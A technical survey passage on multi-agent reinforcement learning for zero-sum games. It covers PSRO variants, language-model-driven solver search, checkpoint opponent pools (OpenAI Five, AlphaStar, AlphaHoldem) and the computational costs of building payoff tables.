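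Anytime double oracle fixes this by picking the mixture over a player's own pool with the best worst-case payoff against all opponent policies in the full game. If a player with A and B in its pool plays A with probability a, the opponent earns a by playing B and 2(1 − a) by playing C. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at a = 2/3, where exploitability is 2/3. Exploitability can't rise in later rounds, because a larger pool still allows every mixture the smaller one did.

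On weighted rock-paper-scissors, the rule changes round 2. The least exploitable mixture of rock and paper is 1/4 rock and 3/4 paper, with an exploitability of 1/4, compared with 1 for the ordinary meta-game solution. Paper and scissors are both best responses to this mixture. Paper is already in the pool, and adding it again would leave the algorithm stuck, so anytime double oracle always picks a best response that the pool doesn't yet contain. It therefore adds scissors, and round 3 reaches the equilibrium as before.

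Finding that mixture exactly means solving a game in which one player can use any policy, which is too large a problem in most games of interest. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical version, Anytime PSRO, which trains the opponent's response and adjusts the mixture at the same time. After every few updates to the response, a low-regret learner shifts weight towards the pool policies that do better against it. This takes no more games than PSRO, because the only change is that the mixture moves during the round.

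If the inner responses were exact and the learner solved each player's problem to within ε, NashConv could rise by at most 2ε between rounds. In practice the responses are approximate, but Anytime PSRO still lowered exploitability almost steadily in most tests. On a tiny version of Battleship, its results varied more than PSRO's, and McAleer and colleagues suspect that the rounds were too short for the mixture to settle.

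### Games that need an enormous pool

A pool of deterministic policies can't produce a mixed equilibrium until it holds enough of the policies that the equilibrium mixes. Suppose seven moves are arranged in a ring, and each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium is to play all seven with equal probability, so double oracle has to add every move to reach it. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a ring of six, but the even number weakens the point because playing every second move with probability 1/3 is already an equilibrium.

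Zhang and Sandholm proved that the pools can do worse than this even when the equilibrium needs no mixing. In their example, two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players always name n − 1. But if both pools start at some number M, the best response is M + 1, which earns two points, while anything higher earns one. The pools therefore move up one number at a time, and exploitability stays at 2 until they reach n − 1.

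The players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A program that plays the game needs only a few states per digit to track who is ahead and whether the gap could still be exactly one. With 20 digits there are more than a million numbers, and double oracle needs hundreds of thousands of rounds from a random start. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the best response and the meta-game solution are unique in every round.

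In poker, unlike in the number game, every sequence of deals and bets leads to its own position, so the game forms a tree. The number game is small only because many sequences of digits lead to the same state, and it would be exponentially large if written out as a tree. Zhang and Sandholm also prove an exponential bound for zero-sum trees, but their example requires double oracle to start from badly chosen policies and make the worst possible choice at every tie. The bound also fails if the algorithm adds only responses that gain at least some fixed amount. Whether double oracle can be this slow on poker-like games under ordinary tie-breaking remains open. These results don't contradict double oracle's good record in practice, but they rule out any general guarantee that a modest pool will be enough.

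### Mixing at every decision

PSRO adds many unnecessary policies because it mixes over them only once, before the game starts. In an example from the XDO paper, player one picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games, both players see which, and they play it. A deterministic policy for player two specifies a move for each game, so there are nine. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses from 150 random starts, and in 122 of the runs it added all nine. With ten games to choose from, player two would have 59,049 deterministic policies.

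XDO, or extensive-form double oracle, needs only three policies: rock in both games, paper in both and scissors in both. At each information state, it allows every action that at least one pool policy would take there, so a player can combine one policy's move in the first game with another's in the second. It then solves this restricted game with a method such as CFR, finds best responses to the solution and adds them to the pool.

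XDO also has a better bound on the number of rounds than PSRO. Every round except the last must add a new action at some information state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of information states, counting the final positions. PSRO's bound is the number of deterministic policies, which is exponentially larger. On Leduc poker with exact best responses, PSRO was significantly more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after 7.

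Each round of XDO takes more computation than a round of PSRO, because XDO's restricted game is much larger than PSRO's payoff table. XDO works best when an equilibrium uses few of the actions at each decision, which keeps the restricted game small. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses a version of XDO that solves the restricted game to within an error threshold and halves that threshold each time it reaches it. Each halving can require four times as many iterations, so ten of them multiply the work by about a million, and in the worst case the total grows exponentially with the number of information states. A version that adds best responses every 50 iterations did much better on a sequential version of the game Colonel Blotto.

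For large games, McAleer and colleagues built a neural version called NXDO, which uses NFSP to learn which policy from the pool should make the next move at each decision. On Leduc poker with 20 copies of every action, NXDO was less exploitable than both PSRO and NFSP. The margin was smaller than in the exact experiments because solving the restricted game used a large share of the training games.

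### Adding a mixed policy

Self-Play PSRO still mixes over the pool's policies at the start of the game, but it changes which policies are added to the pool. Adding an equilibrium policy would end the run in one round, whatever else the pool held. Finding such a policy is the original problem, but adding a rough approximation of it may still help more than adding another deterministic best response.

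Each round trains three things at once for each player:

1. The opponent's response learns to beat the player's current mixture.
2. A new policy for the player learns to beat that response.
3. A low-regret learner adjusts the weights of the mixture, which already includes the new policy.

The new policy keeps changing as the opponent's response changes, so its average over the round is a mixed policy. At the end of the round, the trainer adds both this average and the ordinary best response to the pool. The new policy can learn from games the opponent's response already plays, so the method needs the computation to train another network but no extra games.

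Self-Play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, small Battleship and a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, often from the first round. After five rounds of repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had far more weight in the mixture than the best responses, which suggests that the averaged policies account for the improvement. The benefit is largest early on. McAleer and colleagues found that Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO and can get slightly worse, because the low-regret learner has to assign weight to a policy that is still changing. They suggest switching to Anytime PSRO after some rounds but have no principled rule for when.

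### Training several responses at once

PSRO can't start a new response until the last one is finished. In a large game, each response takes a long reinforcement learning run, and each new network has to relearn the basics. Lanctot and colleagues tried to solve this with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against a mixture of the levels below. But the lower levels keep changing during training, so the levels above have to keep adapting to them. DCH also requires guessing in advance how many levels the game needs.

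*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several learners at once, arranged in a stack. Each learner trains against the frozen pool and any learners below it, so the lowest trains only against the pool. When the lowest learner stops improving, the method freezes it, adds it to the pool, and starts a new learner at the top. Every policy that enters the pool has finished its training against a fixed mixture, exactly as in PSRO, so the method keeps double oracle's guarantee when the responses are exact. The higher learners get a head start, but they practise against opponents that are still changing, so the speed-up is smaller than the number of learners.

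Shortcuts that change which opponents a learner meets can break the guarantee. Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against the policies it beats or ties with. McAleer and colleagues add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that wins 2/5 of a point against each of the other three, which makes it the only equilibrium move. Once the pool holds rock, paper and scissors, double oracle responds to an equal mixture of the three, against which only the fourth move has a positive average payoff. Rectified PSRO instead trains rock's successor against only rock and scissors. Rock averages 1/2 against those two, more than the fourth move's 2/5, so the method adds rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the method stops without trying the fourth move.

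On Leduc poker with three learners, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme in which all three trained against the same frozen mixture. In Barrage Stratego, after 820,000 training games, it won 71 per cent of its games on average against four existing programs. Those programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players, so the result was modest compared with Ataraxos's later win over Pim Niemeijer at the same variant.

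### The whole pool in one network

*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) addresses the wasted relearning more directly by storing every policy in one network. The network receives a description of an opponent mixture as an extra input and plays its response to that mixture. Skills that every policy needs, such as how to move in a simulated football game, then have to be learned only once.

NeuPL also trains all its policies at the same time and never treats one as finished. A response that stalled early can improve later, when the shared network has learned something useful from another policy. The solver gives a new policy its own training target only once the previous policy has a positive weight in the meta-game equilibrium, so the pool grows as needed. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors run, the first three policies became the three pure moves, and the last policy then trained against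 a mixture of them.

Liu and colleagues prove that NeuPL converges to the same kind of sequence of best responses as PSRO if the learner is good enough, each policy trains only against earlier ones, and the solver always returns the same equilibrium when there are several. Reinforcement learning again can't guarantee the first condition. NeuPL's pool is also less stable than PSRO's because its policies share weights. Updating the newest policy changes weights that the older ones use, so training has to keep rehearsing the older policies to preserve them.

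Besides training against the mixtures that the solver picks, Simplex-NeuPL occasionally trains against one drawn at random from all possible mixtures, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues. This is meant to teach a single network to respond to any combination of opponents in the pool.

### Using language models to search for a better solver

Researchers designed all of these variants by hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. They gave it the code for two PSRO solvers, one that sets the mixture for training and one that sets the mixture for the final result. Both started with uniform weighting. In each step, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a promising version, and the system ran the new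 code on four small games and kept it if it worked. The system scored each version by exploitability after 100 rounds of PSRO, with exact best responses and exact payoff tables.

The search produced a complicated solver called SHOR-PSRO, which combined a form of regret matching with a pull towards the single best policy in the pool, a bonus for rarely used policies, and settings that changed on a schedule. Li and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on 14 other games. Exploitability on a typical new game was about 18 times higher without the regret matching, but slightly lower without the pull towards the best policy. The model had added details that did not improve the method on games outside its training set.

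They reduced the solver to its core, which they called PM-PSRO. It is regret matching, except that it compares each policy's payoff with the unweighted average payoff across the pool rather than with the current mixture's payoff. It also runs more steps as the pool grows and uses the averaged mixture for both training and the final result. On the new games, its exploitability was typically about 13 per cent lower than SHOR-PSRO's. Both solvers were among the best three on all 18 games, in a comparison that included the exact equilibrium solver for two-player games.

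This simple change means that PM-PSRO does not really solve the meta-game. Suppose its mixture is an equilibrium that leaves some bad policies unused. Every policy in use then gets the same payoff, which is above the pool's average, so all of them gain weight at the same rate. The mixture drifts towards equal weights, even if the equilibrium weights are unequal. That may help during training because the next response meets a wider range of opponents, which is also why Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum share. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges.

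They ran the same search on CFR, with even better results. The evolved version had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games. On unfamiliar games, its most important new feature was leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average policy, so that poor early play doesn't affect the result. Without this delay, exploitability was about a hundred times higher. All the runs lasted 1,000 rounds, though, so other lengths may need a different delay.

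The PSRO results come from a single run of the search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information states. The tests also used exact responses and payoffs, so they left out the errors that dominate in large games, where reinforcement learning produces the policies and simulation estimates the payoffs. Li and colleagues plan to extend the search to deep reinforcement learning.

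## Training against a pool of past checkpoints

Every policy in a PSRO pool needs its own reinforcement learning run. A cheaper and more common kind of pool comes from one learner that trains continuously while the trainer saves frozen copies of it:

1. Start with one policy and an empty pool.
2. Before each game, pick the current model as the opponent with a set probability, and otherwise pick a checkpoint from the pool.
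3. After a batch of games, update the learner with an algorithm such as PPO.
4. At regular intervals, add a copy of the learner to the pool. If the pool is full, remove a checkpoint.
5. Return to step 2. The output is usually the newest network.

### When to save and what to keep

Checkpoints saved very close together are nearly identical, while widely spaced ones can miss strategies that the learner used only briefly. McDonald and colleagues save their fighting-game policy every 200 batches (614,400 steps), which gives about 40 checkpoints over a run. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trains agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens and saves a checkpoint every 10,000 games, or 125 over a run. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on drone racing, saves one every 100 iterations, or about 55.

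The simplest rule is to keep every past checkpoint, as Ananda Kumar does. Systems with a fixed number of slots usually keep the latest few, a random sample or the strongest few.

Keeping only the latest few checkpoints gives the learner strong opponents, but it can let the learner forget how to beat older ones. Suppose that in weighted rock-paper-scissors each new policy is the best response to an equal mixture of the last two checkpoints, both of which start as rock, and that the learner keeps its current move when there is a tie. The new policies are paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, and the sequence then repeats. Training against only the latest policy returns to rock after three phases, so the two-checkpoint window only doubles the length of the cycle.

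McDonald and colleagues use a pool of 16 slots and fill it by reservoir sampling, the method NFSP uses for its memory of past play, so at the end of the run each of the 40 checkpoints has a 16 in 40 chance of being in the pool.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues, in *AlphaHoldem*, keep the K checkpoints with the highest Elo ratings. This gives the learner strong opponents from different stages of training, but selecting by a single rating can discard a useful opponent when strategies beat one another in a circle. Suppose the checkpoints are rock, paper and scissors, and rock's win over scissors counts double. Rock then earns a total of 1 against the other two, paper earns 0 and scissors earns −1, so a pool with two slots would drop scissors. The best response to an equal mixture of rock and paper is to play paper, and the pool no longer contains the one move that beats it. Ananda Kumar found such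 circles among trained agents, in 15 per cent of the trios that can be drawn from the 20 highest-rated.

### How many games to play against the current model

McDonald and colleagues play 80 per cent of games against the current model and the rest against the pool. Ananda Kumar's learners draw every opponent from the pool. Games against the current model expose the learner to the newest strategies and are usually evenly matched, so it learns quickly. But they also bring back the cycling problem.

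In weighted rock-paper-scissors, with a pool of rock, paper and scissors checkpoints in equal numbers, a learner that trains to an exact best response in every phase keeps cycling unless more than three quarters of its games are against the pool. Suppose the current model always plays paper and the learner plays a fraction q of its games against the pool. Scissors then earns 1 − 4q/3 on average, rock earns 4q/3 − 1 and paper earns 0, so scissors is the best response as long as q is below 3/4. The threshold is the same when the current model plays rock. When it plays scissors, rock is the best response for any q.

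Real learners take small steps and usually have an entropy bonus, which also help to stop the cycle. But the calculation suggests that giving the pool a 20 per cent share mainly keeps the learner from forgetting old opponents and does little to change which strategy is best.

### Uniform and prioritised sampling

The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is uniformly at random. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the learner then plays many games against opponents too weak or too strong for it to learn anything from.

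Prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, weights checkpoints by the learner's results against them. It comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe. If the learner beats checkpoint i with probability xᵢ, it plays that checkpoint with probability

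f(xᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the pool. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that often beat the learner. A larger exponent p concentrates more games on the hardest ones. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents at about the learner's own level. It suits a struggling learner, which learns little from losing nearly every game.

Suppose the learner beats the pool's three checkpoints in 90, 60 and 30 per cent of games. With p = ½, the exponent McDonald and colleagues use, the weights are √0.1 = 0.316, √0.4 = 0.632 and √0.7 = 0.837. Dividing each by their sum, 1.785, gives shares of about 18, 35 and 47 per cent.

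| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 60% | Beaten 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| (1 − x)² | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| x(1 − x) | 17% | 44% | 39% |

These are shares of the pool games only. If 80 per cent of all games are against the current model, the three checkpoints get about 4, 7 and 9 per cent of the total.

The exponent p matters most when a pool contains one rare but effective counter-strategy. Suppose the learner beats 99 checkpoints 95 per cent of the time but wins only 10 per cent of its games against the hundredth. Uniform sampling plays that opponent in 1 per cent of pool games, so the learner loses little by ignoring it. With p = ½ the opponent appears in 4 per cent of pool games, and with p = 2 it appears in 77 per cent.

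Prioritised sampling also needs up-to-date win rates. If the learner beats a checkpoint every time, that checkpoint's default weight is zero and the two never play again, so you can't tell from the training games if the learner later forgets how to beat it. AlphaStar therefore ran separate evaluation games throughout training, and McDonald and colleagues play some every time they save a checkpoint. Ananda Kumar estimates win rates from the last 50 training games against each opponent, but gives every opponent a minimum weight and draws 30 per cent of opponents uniformly. Even if neither player's strength changes, a win rate from 50 games has a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

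Turn order can also bias the win rates. Ananda Kumar's learner always moved first during training, and the first player won 63 per cent of games between the trained agents, so an exact copy of the learner would have looked like a slightly weak opponent. Alternating which player moves first avoids this bias.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each team sees only in part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it with PPO between June 2018 and April 2019. Five copies of one network controlled a team. The newest version played 80 per cent of its games against itself and 20 per cent against past versions. Playing past versions was meant to prevent what the paper calls strategy collapse, in which a learner needs only a few strategies to beat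 its latest predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else.

The trainer added a checkpoint to the pool every ten iterations. Each checkpoint i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(qᵢ). When the learner lost to a checkpoint, the score stayed the same. When the learner won, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

N is the number of checkpoints and η is 0.01. Checkpoints that the system chooses more often have more chances to lose to the learner, and dividing by pᵢ corrects for this. On average, each pool game lowers a checkpoint's score by η/N times the learner's win rate against it, regardless of how often the system chooses that checkpoint.

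With the same three win rates as before and equal starting scores, 1,000 pool games would lower the scores by 3, 2 and 1 on average, giving shares of roughly 9, 24 and 67 per cent. After another 1,000 games the shares would be about 2, 12 and 87 per cent. PFSP's shares depend only on current win rates, while this rule keeps shifting games towards the harder opponents as long as the win rates differ. New checkpoints start with the highest score in the pool, so the learner meets them soon after they join.

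The scores also showed how fast the learner was improving. Early in training, old versions quickly became useless as opponents, and their scores dropped. Later, the learner played a much wider range of past versions, because progress had slowed and older ones could still challenge it.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether people could find ways to exploit it. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. The results show that the whole system worked, but they are little evidence of how much the 80–20 split helped. Berner and colleagues write that they chose many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

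### AlphaStar's league

A learner's own checkpoints contain only strategies it has already used. AlphaStar's training added other learners to find weaknesses. It began with networks that imitated human players, one for each of the game's three races (the sides players can choose). Twelve agents then trained for 44 days: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each regularly added frozen copies of itself to a shared pool called the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

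| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a copy to the league | Restart from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% PFSP over all past players, 15% PFSP over past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
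| League exploiter | PFSP over all past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

If a main agent has forgotten nothing and faces no strong exploiters, the 15 per cent goes to games against the current main agents. While a main exploiter wins less than 20 per cent of its games against the current main agents, it plays half its games against their older copies, chosen with the x(1 − x) weighting.

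An exploiter only has to find one strategy that works against its targets, even if many other players could beat that strategy. Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, PFSP makes the main agents play it often until they learn to beat it. Restarting the exploiters lets them look for a different weakness.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a simpler setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion steps. They measured Elo ratings against a fixed set of test agents:

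| League | Main agent's rating |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| With main exploiters | 1693 |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 |

Under the paper's rating model, the 284-point difference between the top and bottom rows means the top one would win about 76 per cent of games against the bottom one. The test agents included 40 early players from a full league run, which may have favoured the full league.

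The other comparison used main agents only and varied their opponents:

| Opponents | Main agent's rating |
|---|---|
| Half current model, half PFSP | 1540 |
| Current model only | 1519 |
| PFSP only | 1273 |
| Uniform sampling of past players | 1143 |

Adding the pool to ordinary self-play barely raised the rating, so most of the playing strength came from games against the current model. The pool did reduce forgetting, which Vinyals and colleagues measured as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. This was 46 per cent with pure self-play and about 70 per cent with each of the three methods that used a pool.

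AlphaStar also regularised its agents by penalising them for moving away from the network trained to imitate human players. The human data mattered more for strength than the design of the league. Without any human data, the rating fell from 1540 to 149.

The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active ranked players on the game's European server. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation doesn't directly measure whether someone could exploit them over repeated games. Matches between agents in training showed that such weaknesses could exist. The league's players formed about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, with each player beating the next at least 70 per cent of the time. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

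### AlphaHoldem

AlphaHoldem plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Zhao and colleagues wanted opponents as varied as AlphaStar's without the computation needed to train several agents. They trained one learner against its K best past versions and updated the versions' Elo ratings as they played one another. Training took three days on one server with eight graphics processors and 64 processor cores.

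They compared this with other self-play methods, using the same number of training samples for each:

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| K best past versions | 1597 |
| Current model only | 1033 |
| Single best past version | 1024 |
| Versions from a recent window | 931 |
| Several agents training together | 892 |

Playing against only the current model beat two of the methods that used more opponents, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that more complex schemes need more data. The equal budget particularly disadvantages the last method, because several agents have to share it. The ratings also measure wins against the other versions in the test, not exploitability.

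AlphaHoldem beat Slumbot, the champion of the 2018 computer poker competition, by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95 per cent margin of 16. It won 17 ± 22 against OpenStack, the team's own reimplementation of the expert-level program DeepStack, and 10 ± 65 against four professionals. The last two ranges include zero, so those matches don't show that AlphaHoldem was stronger than OpenStack or the professionals, although the paper describes the OpenStack result as a statistically significant win.

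### What remains of the guarantee

*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II system, gives the usual theoretical case for checkpoint pools. Playing against randomly chosen past versions is a sampled form of fictitious play, so training should approximate a Nash equilibrium. The argument applies best when the pool keeps every checkpoint and the learner samples opponents from it uniformly, but even then it has two gaps.

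First, each checkpoint is only a few updates away from the last one, so it may be far from a best response to the pool. Fictitious play needs this gap to shrink to zero, and nothing guarantees that it does here.

Checkpoint training also usually outputs the last network, while fictitious play's guarantee covers only the average policy. Using the average would require storing every checkpoint or training a second network as NFSP does. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and AlphaHoldem competed with individual networks instead.

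Prioritised sampling also changes the learner's objective. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the aim of this kind of league training as beating everyone in the population. More formally, Vinyals and colleagues state that uniform sampling maximises the learner's average win rate over the pool, while weighting opponents by (1 − x)^p is a smooth way of maximising its lowest win rate. If every win were worth the same and the pool contained every possible strategy, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate would be an equilibrium policy.

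A pool usually lacks some strategies because it contains only those that training has found, and in poker some wins are much bigger than others. Suppose the pool for weighted rock-paper-scissors has three checkpoints, each always playing a different move, and ties count as half a win. Uniform play wins 50 per cent against each checkpoint, and every other policy has a lower minimum win rate. But because wins with rock count double, uniform play has an exploitability of 1/3.

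Using average payoffs instead of win rates would help, but training would still move away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium policy earns zero against each of the three checkpoints, so the learner would play each one equally often, and the best response to that mixture is to always play rock. Training would push the learner towards rock until its losses to the paper checkpoint made that opponent common enough to stop the drift. A larger exponent would stop it sooner.

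### Adding weak opponents to win more

An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent, but it can win much less than the best response against a weak one. Against a Kuhn poker player who never bets or calls, the best response wins one coin per hand, while an equilibrium policy wins 0.14.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, train a poker program to take advantage of such mistakes. It extends AlphaHoldem with a network that reads the record of previous hands against the same opponent, so the program can adapt during a session. In Leduc poker, its training opponents come from three sources:

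- a league of the five strongest past versions, chosen by Elo ratings that also count the margin of each win
- a buffer of 25 other past versions, which may have useful weaknesses
- eight simple hand-written players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that always calls

Murgoci and colleagues tested the program against the eight hand-written players and twelve others it had never played. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row averages the best possible result against each opponent.

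| Policy | Training opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of past hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Perfect best response | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy against both groups. Without the record of past hands, its winnings fell by about half, so adapting to each opponent accounted for much of the gain.

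The program also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it still plays soundly. This is weak evidence, because an exploitable policy can break even against an equilibrium policy. An opponent could play badly on purpose, then change strategy once the program had adapted. The hand-written players in the Leduc tests never changed their strategies, so the experiment doesn't measure this risk.

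Ananda Kumar's experiments with Exploding Kittens show a trade-off between beating outsiders and beating other well-trained agents. Two training recipes were identical except that one chose opponents only from a set of fixed players, such as a random player and a rule-based bot, at least 40 per cent of the time. Two language models won 7 per cent of their games against agents from that recipe and 15 per cent against agents from the other. But when the 20 best agents from all the recipes played one another, agents from the recipe with more fixed opponents finished 17.7th on average, compared with 14th for agents from the other. Each recipe had only one random seed, so part of the difference may be chance.

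## What each scheme costs to run

Training is only part of the cost of a pool. The trainer also has to measure how the policies do against one another, keep them available as opponents and, at the end, play a mixture of them. A complete account of either scheme includes:

- environment steps, each of which is one move in a simulated game
- gradient steps, each of which updates a network's weights on a small batch of recorded moves
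- evaluation games, which produce a score but no learning
- memory for the stored policies
- the extra time it takes to run many different networks at once
- the cost of playing the final policy or mixture

Papers usually plot results against environment steps, but they differ in which steps they count. In neural-network tests of Self-Play PSRO, McAleer and colleagues estimated each entry of ordinary PSRO's payoff table from 3,000 games and left those games out of ordinary PSRO's step count. Self-Play PSRO doesn't need the table, so counting those games would have widened its lead.

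### A budget of 10 million steps

If each game lasts 20 moves, a limit of 10 million steps allows 500,000 games.

A single model that plays itself makes every move in every game, so it can learn from all 10 million.

In a best-response pool built over 20 rounds, each response gets 500,000 training steps if one network learns both seats, or 250,000 if each seat has its own network. These amounts are realistic for small games. McAleer and colleagues stopped training a response after 300,000 steps in repeated rock-paper-scissors and 750,000 in Liar's Dice. But the frozen opponent makes half the moves, and PPO learns only from the current policy's own moves. The 20 rounds therefore provide 5 million moves to learn from, and no network learns from more than 250,000 unless it builds on an earlier one.

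Estimating the payoff table takes additional steps. A full 20-by-20 table has 400 pairings, and playing 1,000 games of 20 moves for each pairing takes 8 million steps, which brings the total to 18 million. If the total were limited to 10 million, only 100,000 steps would be left to train each response.

The table also takes more steps to update as the pool grows, because adding the k-th policy creates 2k − 1 new pairings. In round 13, the 25 new pairings take 500,000 steps, as many as training the response takes. In round 20, the new pairings take 780,000 steps.

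A checkpoint pool falls between the two. Zhang and colleagues point out that a scheme can skip evaluation if its rule for choosing opponents ignores results, as uniform sampling does. Prioritised sampling needs one win rate per checkpoint, far fewer than a full table requires. Suppose the learner plays a fifth of its games against 16 stored checkpoints, and every 500,000 steps the trainer plays 100 games against each checkpoint to update its win rate. These evaluation games add at most 640,000 steps.

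| | Single model | Checkpoint pool | Best-response pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in training games | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Moves a learner can train on | 10 million | 9 million | 5 million |
| Steps in evaluation games | 0 | up to 0.64 million | 8 million |
| Frozen networks to store | 0 | 16 | 20 |

Storage is rarely a problem. The network that Straka and colleagues trained for the strategy game Generals.io has 15.35 million weights, which take up about 61 megabytes at four bytes each. Twenty copies need 1.2 gigabytes, and 900 copies, the number of players AlphaStar's league reached, would need about 55 gigabytes.

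### How much error the payoff table can have

The standard error for 1,000 win/loss games is highest when the policies are evenly matched, at 1/√1000, or about 0.03. It falls to about 0.02 if one policy wins 90 per cent of the time.

If no entry in the table is wrong by more than δ, a policy in the pool can earn at most δ more against the computed mixture than the table indicates. This holds for both players, so the NashConv of the two mixtures, counting only opponents from the pool, is at most 2δ, and their exploitability is at most δ. The largest error among 400 entries is typically about three standard errors, so the bound on exploitability here is about 0.1.

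That is a worst case, since a mixture over several policies averages out some of the errors. Even so, an improvement of one or two hundredths from one round to the next is weak evidence of progress. Halving the error takes four times as many games, which would bring the table to 32 million steps.

### Cheaper payoff tables

Playing 100 games per pairing reduces the steps needed to fill the table to 0.8 million but raises the standard error to 0.1. That error may be acceptable early on, when policies differ a lot, but it is too large for a pool of similar policies.

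Another option is to leave most of the table empty. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) tested a method that fills only 5 per cent of the cells each time it rebuilds the table and keeps the entries it already has. Over twelve rounds of PSRO and sixteen random seeds, the method caused no measurable loss of quality. The test used synthetic games with 21 strategies per player, so it doesn't show that 5 per cent would be enough for a pool of neural networks.

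Symmetry cuts the number of games by more than half without adding error. If the two seats are identical, a policy averages zero against itself, and swapping two policies reverses the sign of their average result. Only 190 of the 400 pairings therefore need games, which take 3.8 million steps. If the seats differ, assigning them at random before each game gives the same saving, but each player must then use the same mixture of policies whether moving first or second.

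The most drastic way to reduce PSRO's running time is to drop the payoff table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that filling the table takes more time than training the responses. In their example, a four-player game with ten policies per player, adding each player's last policy to the table takes about 3.4 million games, while training one response takes about 10,000. With two players, the same calculation gives 19,000 games for the table, so the imbalance is much smaller.

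The method reuses its training games to fill a rough payoff table. Each new response plays every opponent in the pool while it learns, and its average results go into the table. The pool holds a fixed number of policies, and 30 is the recommended number. When the pool is full, the method solves the table for an equilibrium, sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses, and repeats this with the rest. It then drops the least-used policy in the last group. Dropping the policy with the lowest average result would be simpler, but it could discard a useful counter-strategy, as AlphaHoldem's Elo ranking can.

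Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 times as long as this method on two-player Goofspiel, 2.6 times as long on Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long on three-player Goofspiel. But this method produces a less accurate table, because the responses were still changing when they played the games. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the final mixture harder to choose.

### Cheaper responses

A new response can start from the previous policy instead of random weights, as in most simple self-play schemes, so it doesn't have to relearn the rules and basic tactics. But the new policy may stay close to the old one. If the old policy never plays an action, the new one may take a long time to learn that the action now works.

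*Fusion-PSRO* (2024) starts each response from an average of the stored networks' weights, weighted by the meta-game equilibrium. Averaging weights approximates averaging the policies' outputs only if the networks have similar weights. Two networks trained from separate random starts can play alike with very different weights, and their average may play badly. Whichever starting weights the trainer chooses, the trainer should probably reset the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Liu and colleagues found that resetting it each round generally improved PSRO, although most open-source versions don't.

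Training several responses in parallel, as Pipeline PSRO does, saves time but doesn't reduce the number of training steps. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, identifies three things that can run in parallel: the two players' responses, the pairings in the payoff table, and the games within each pairing. No implementation at the time ran all three in parallel.

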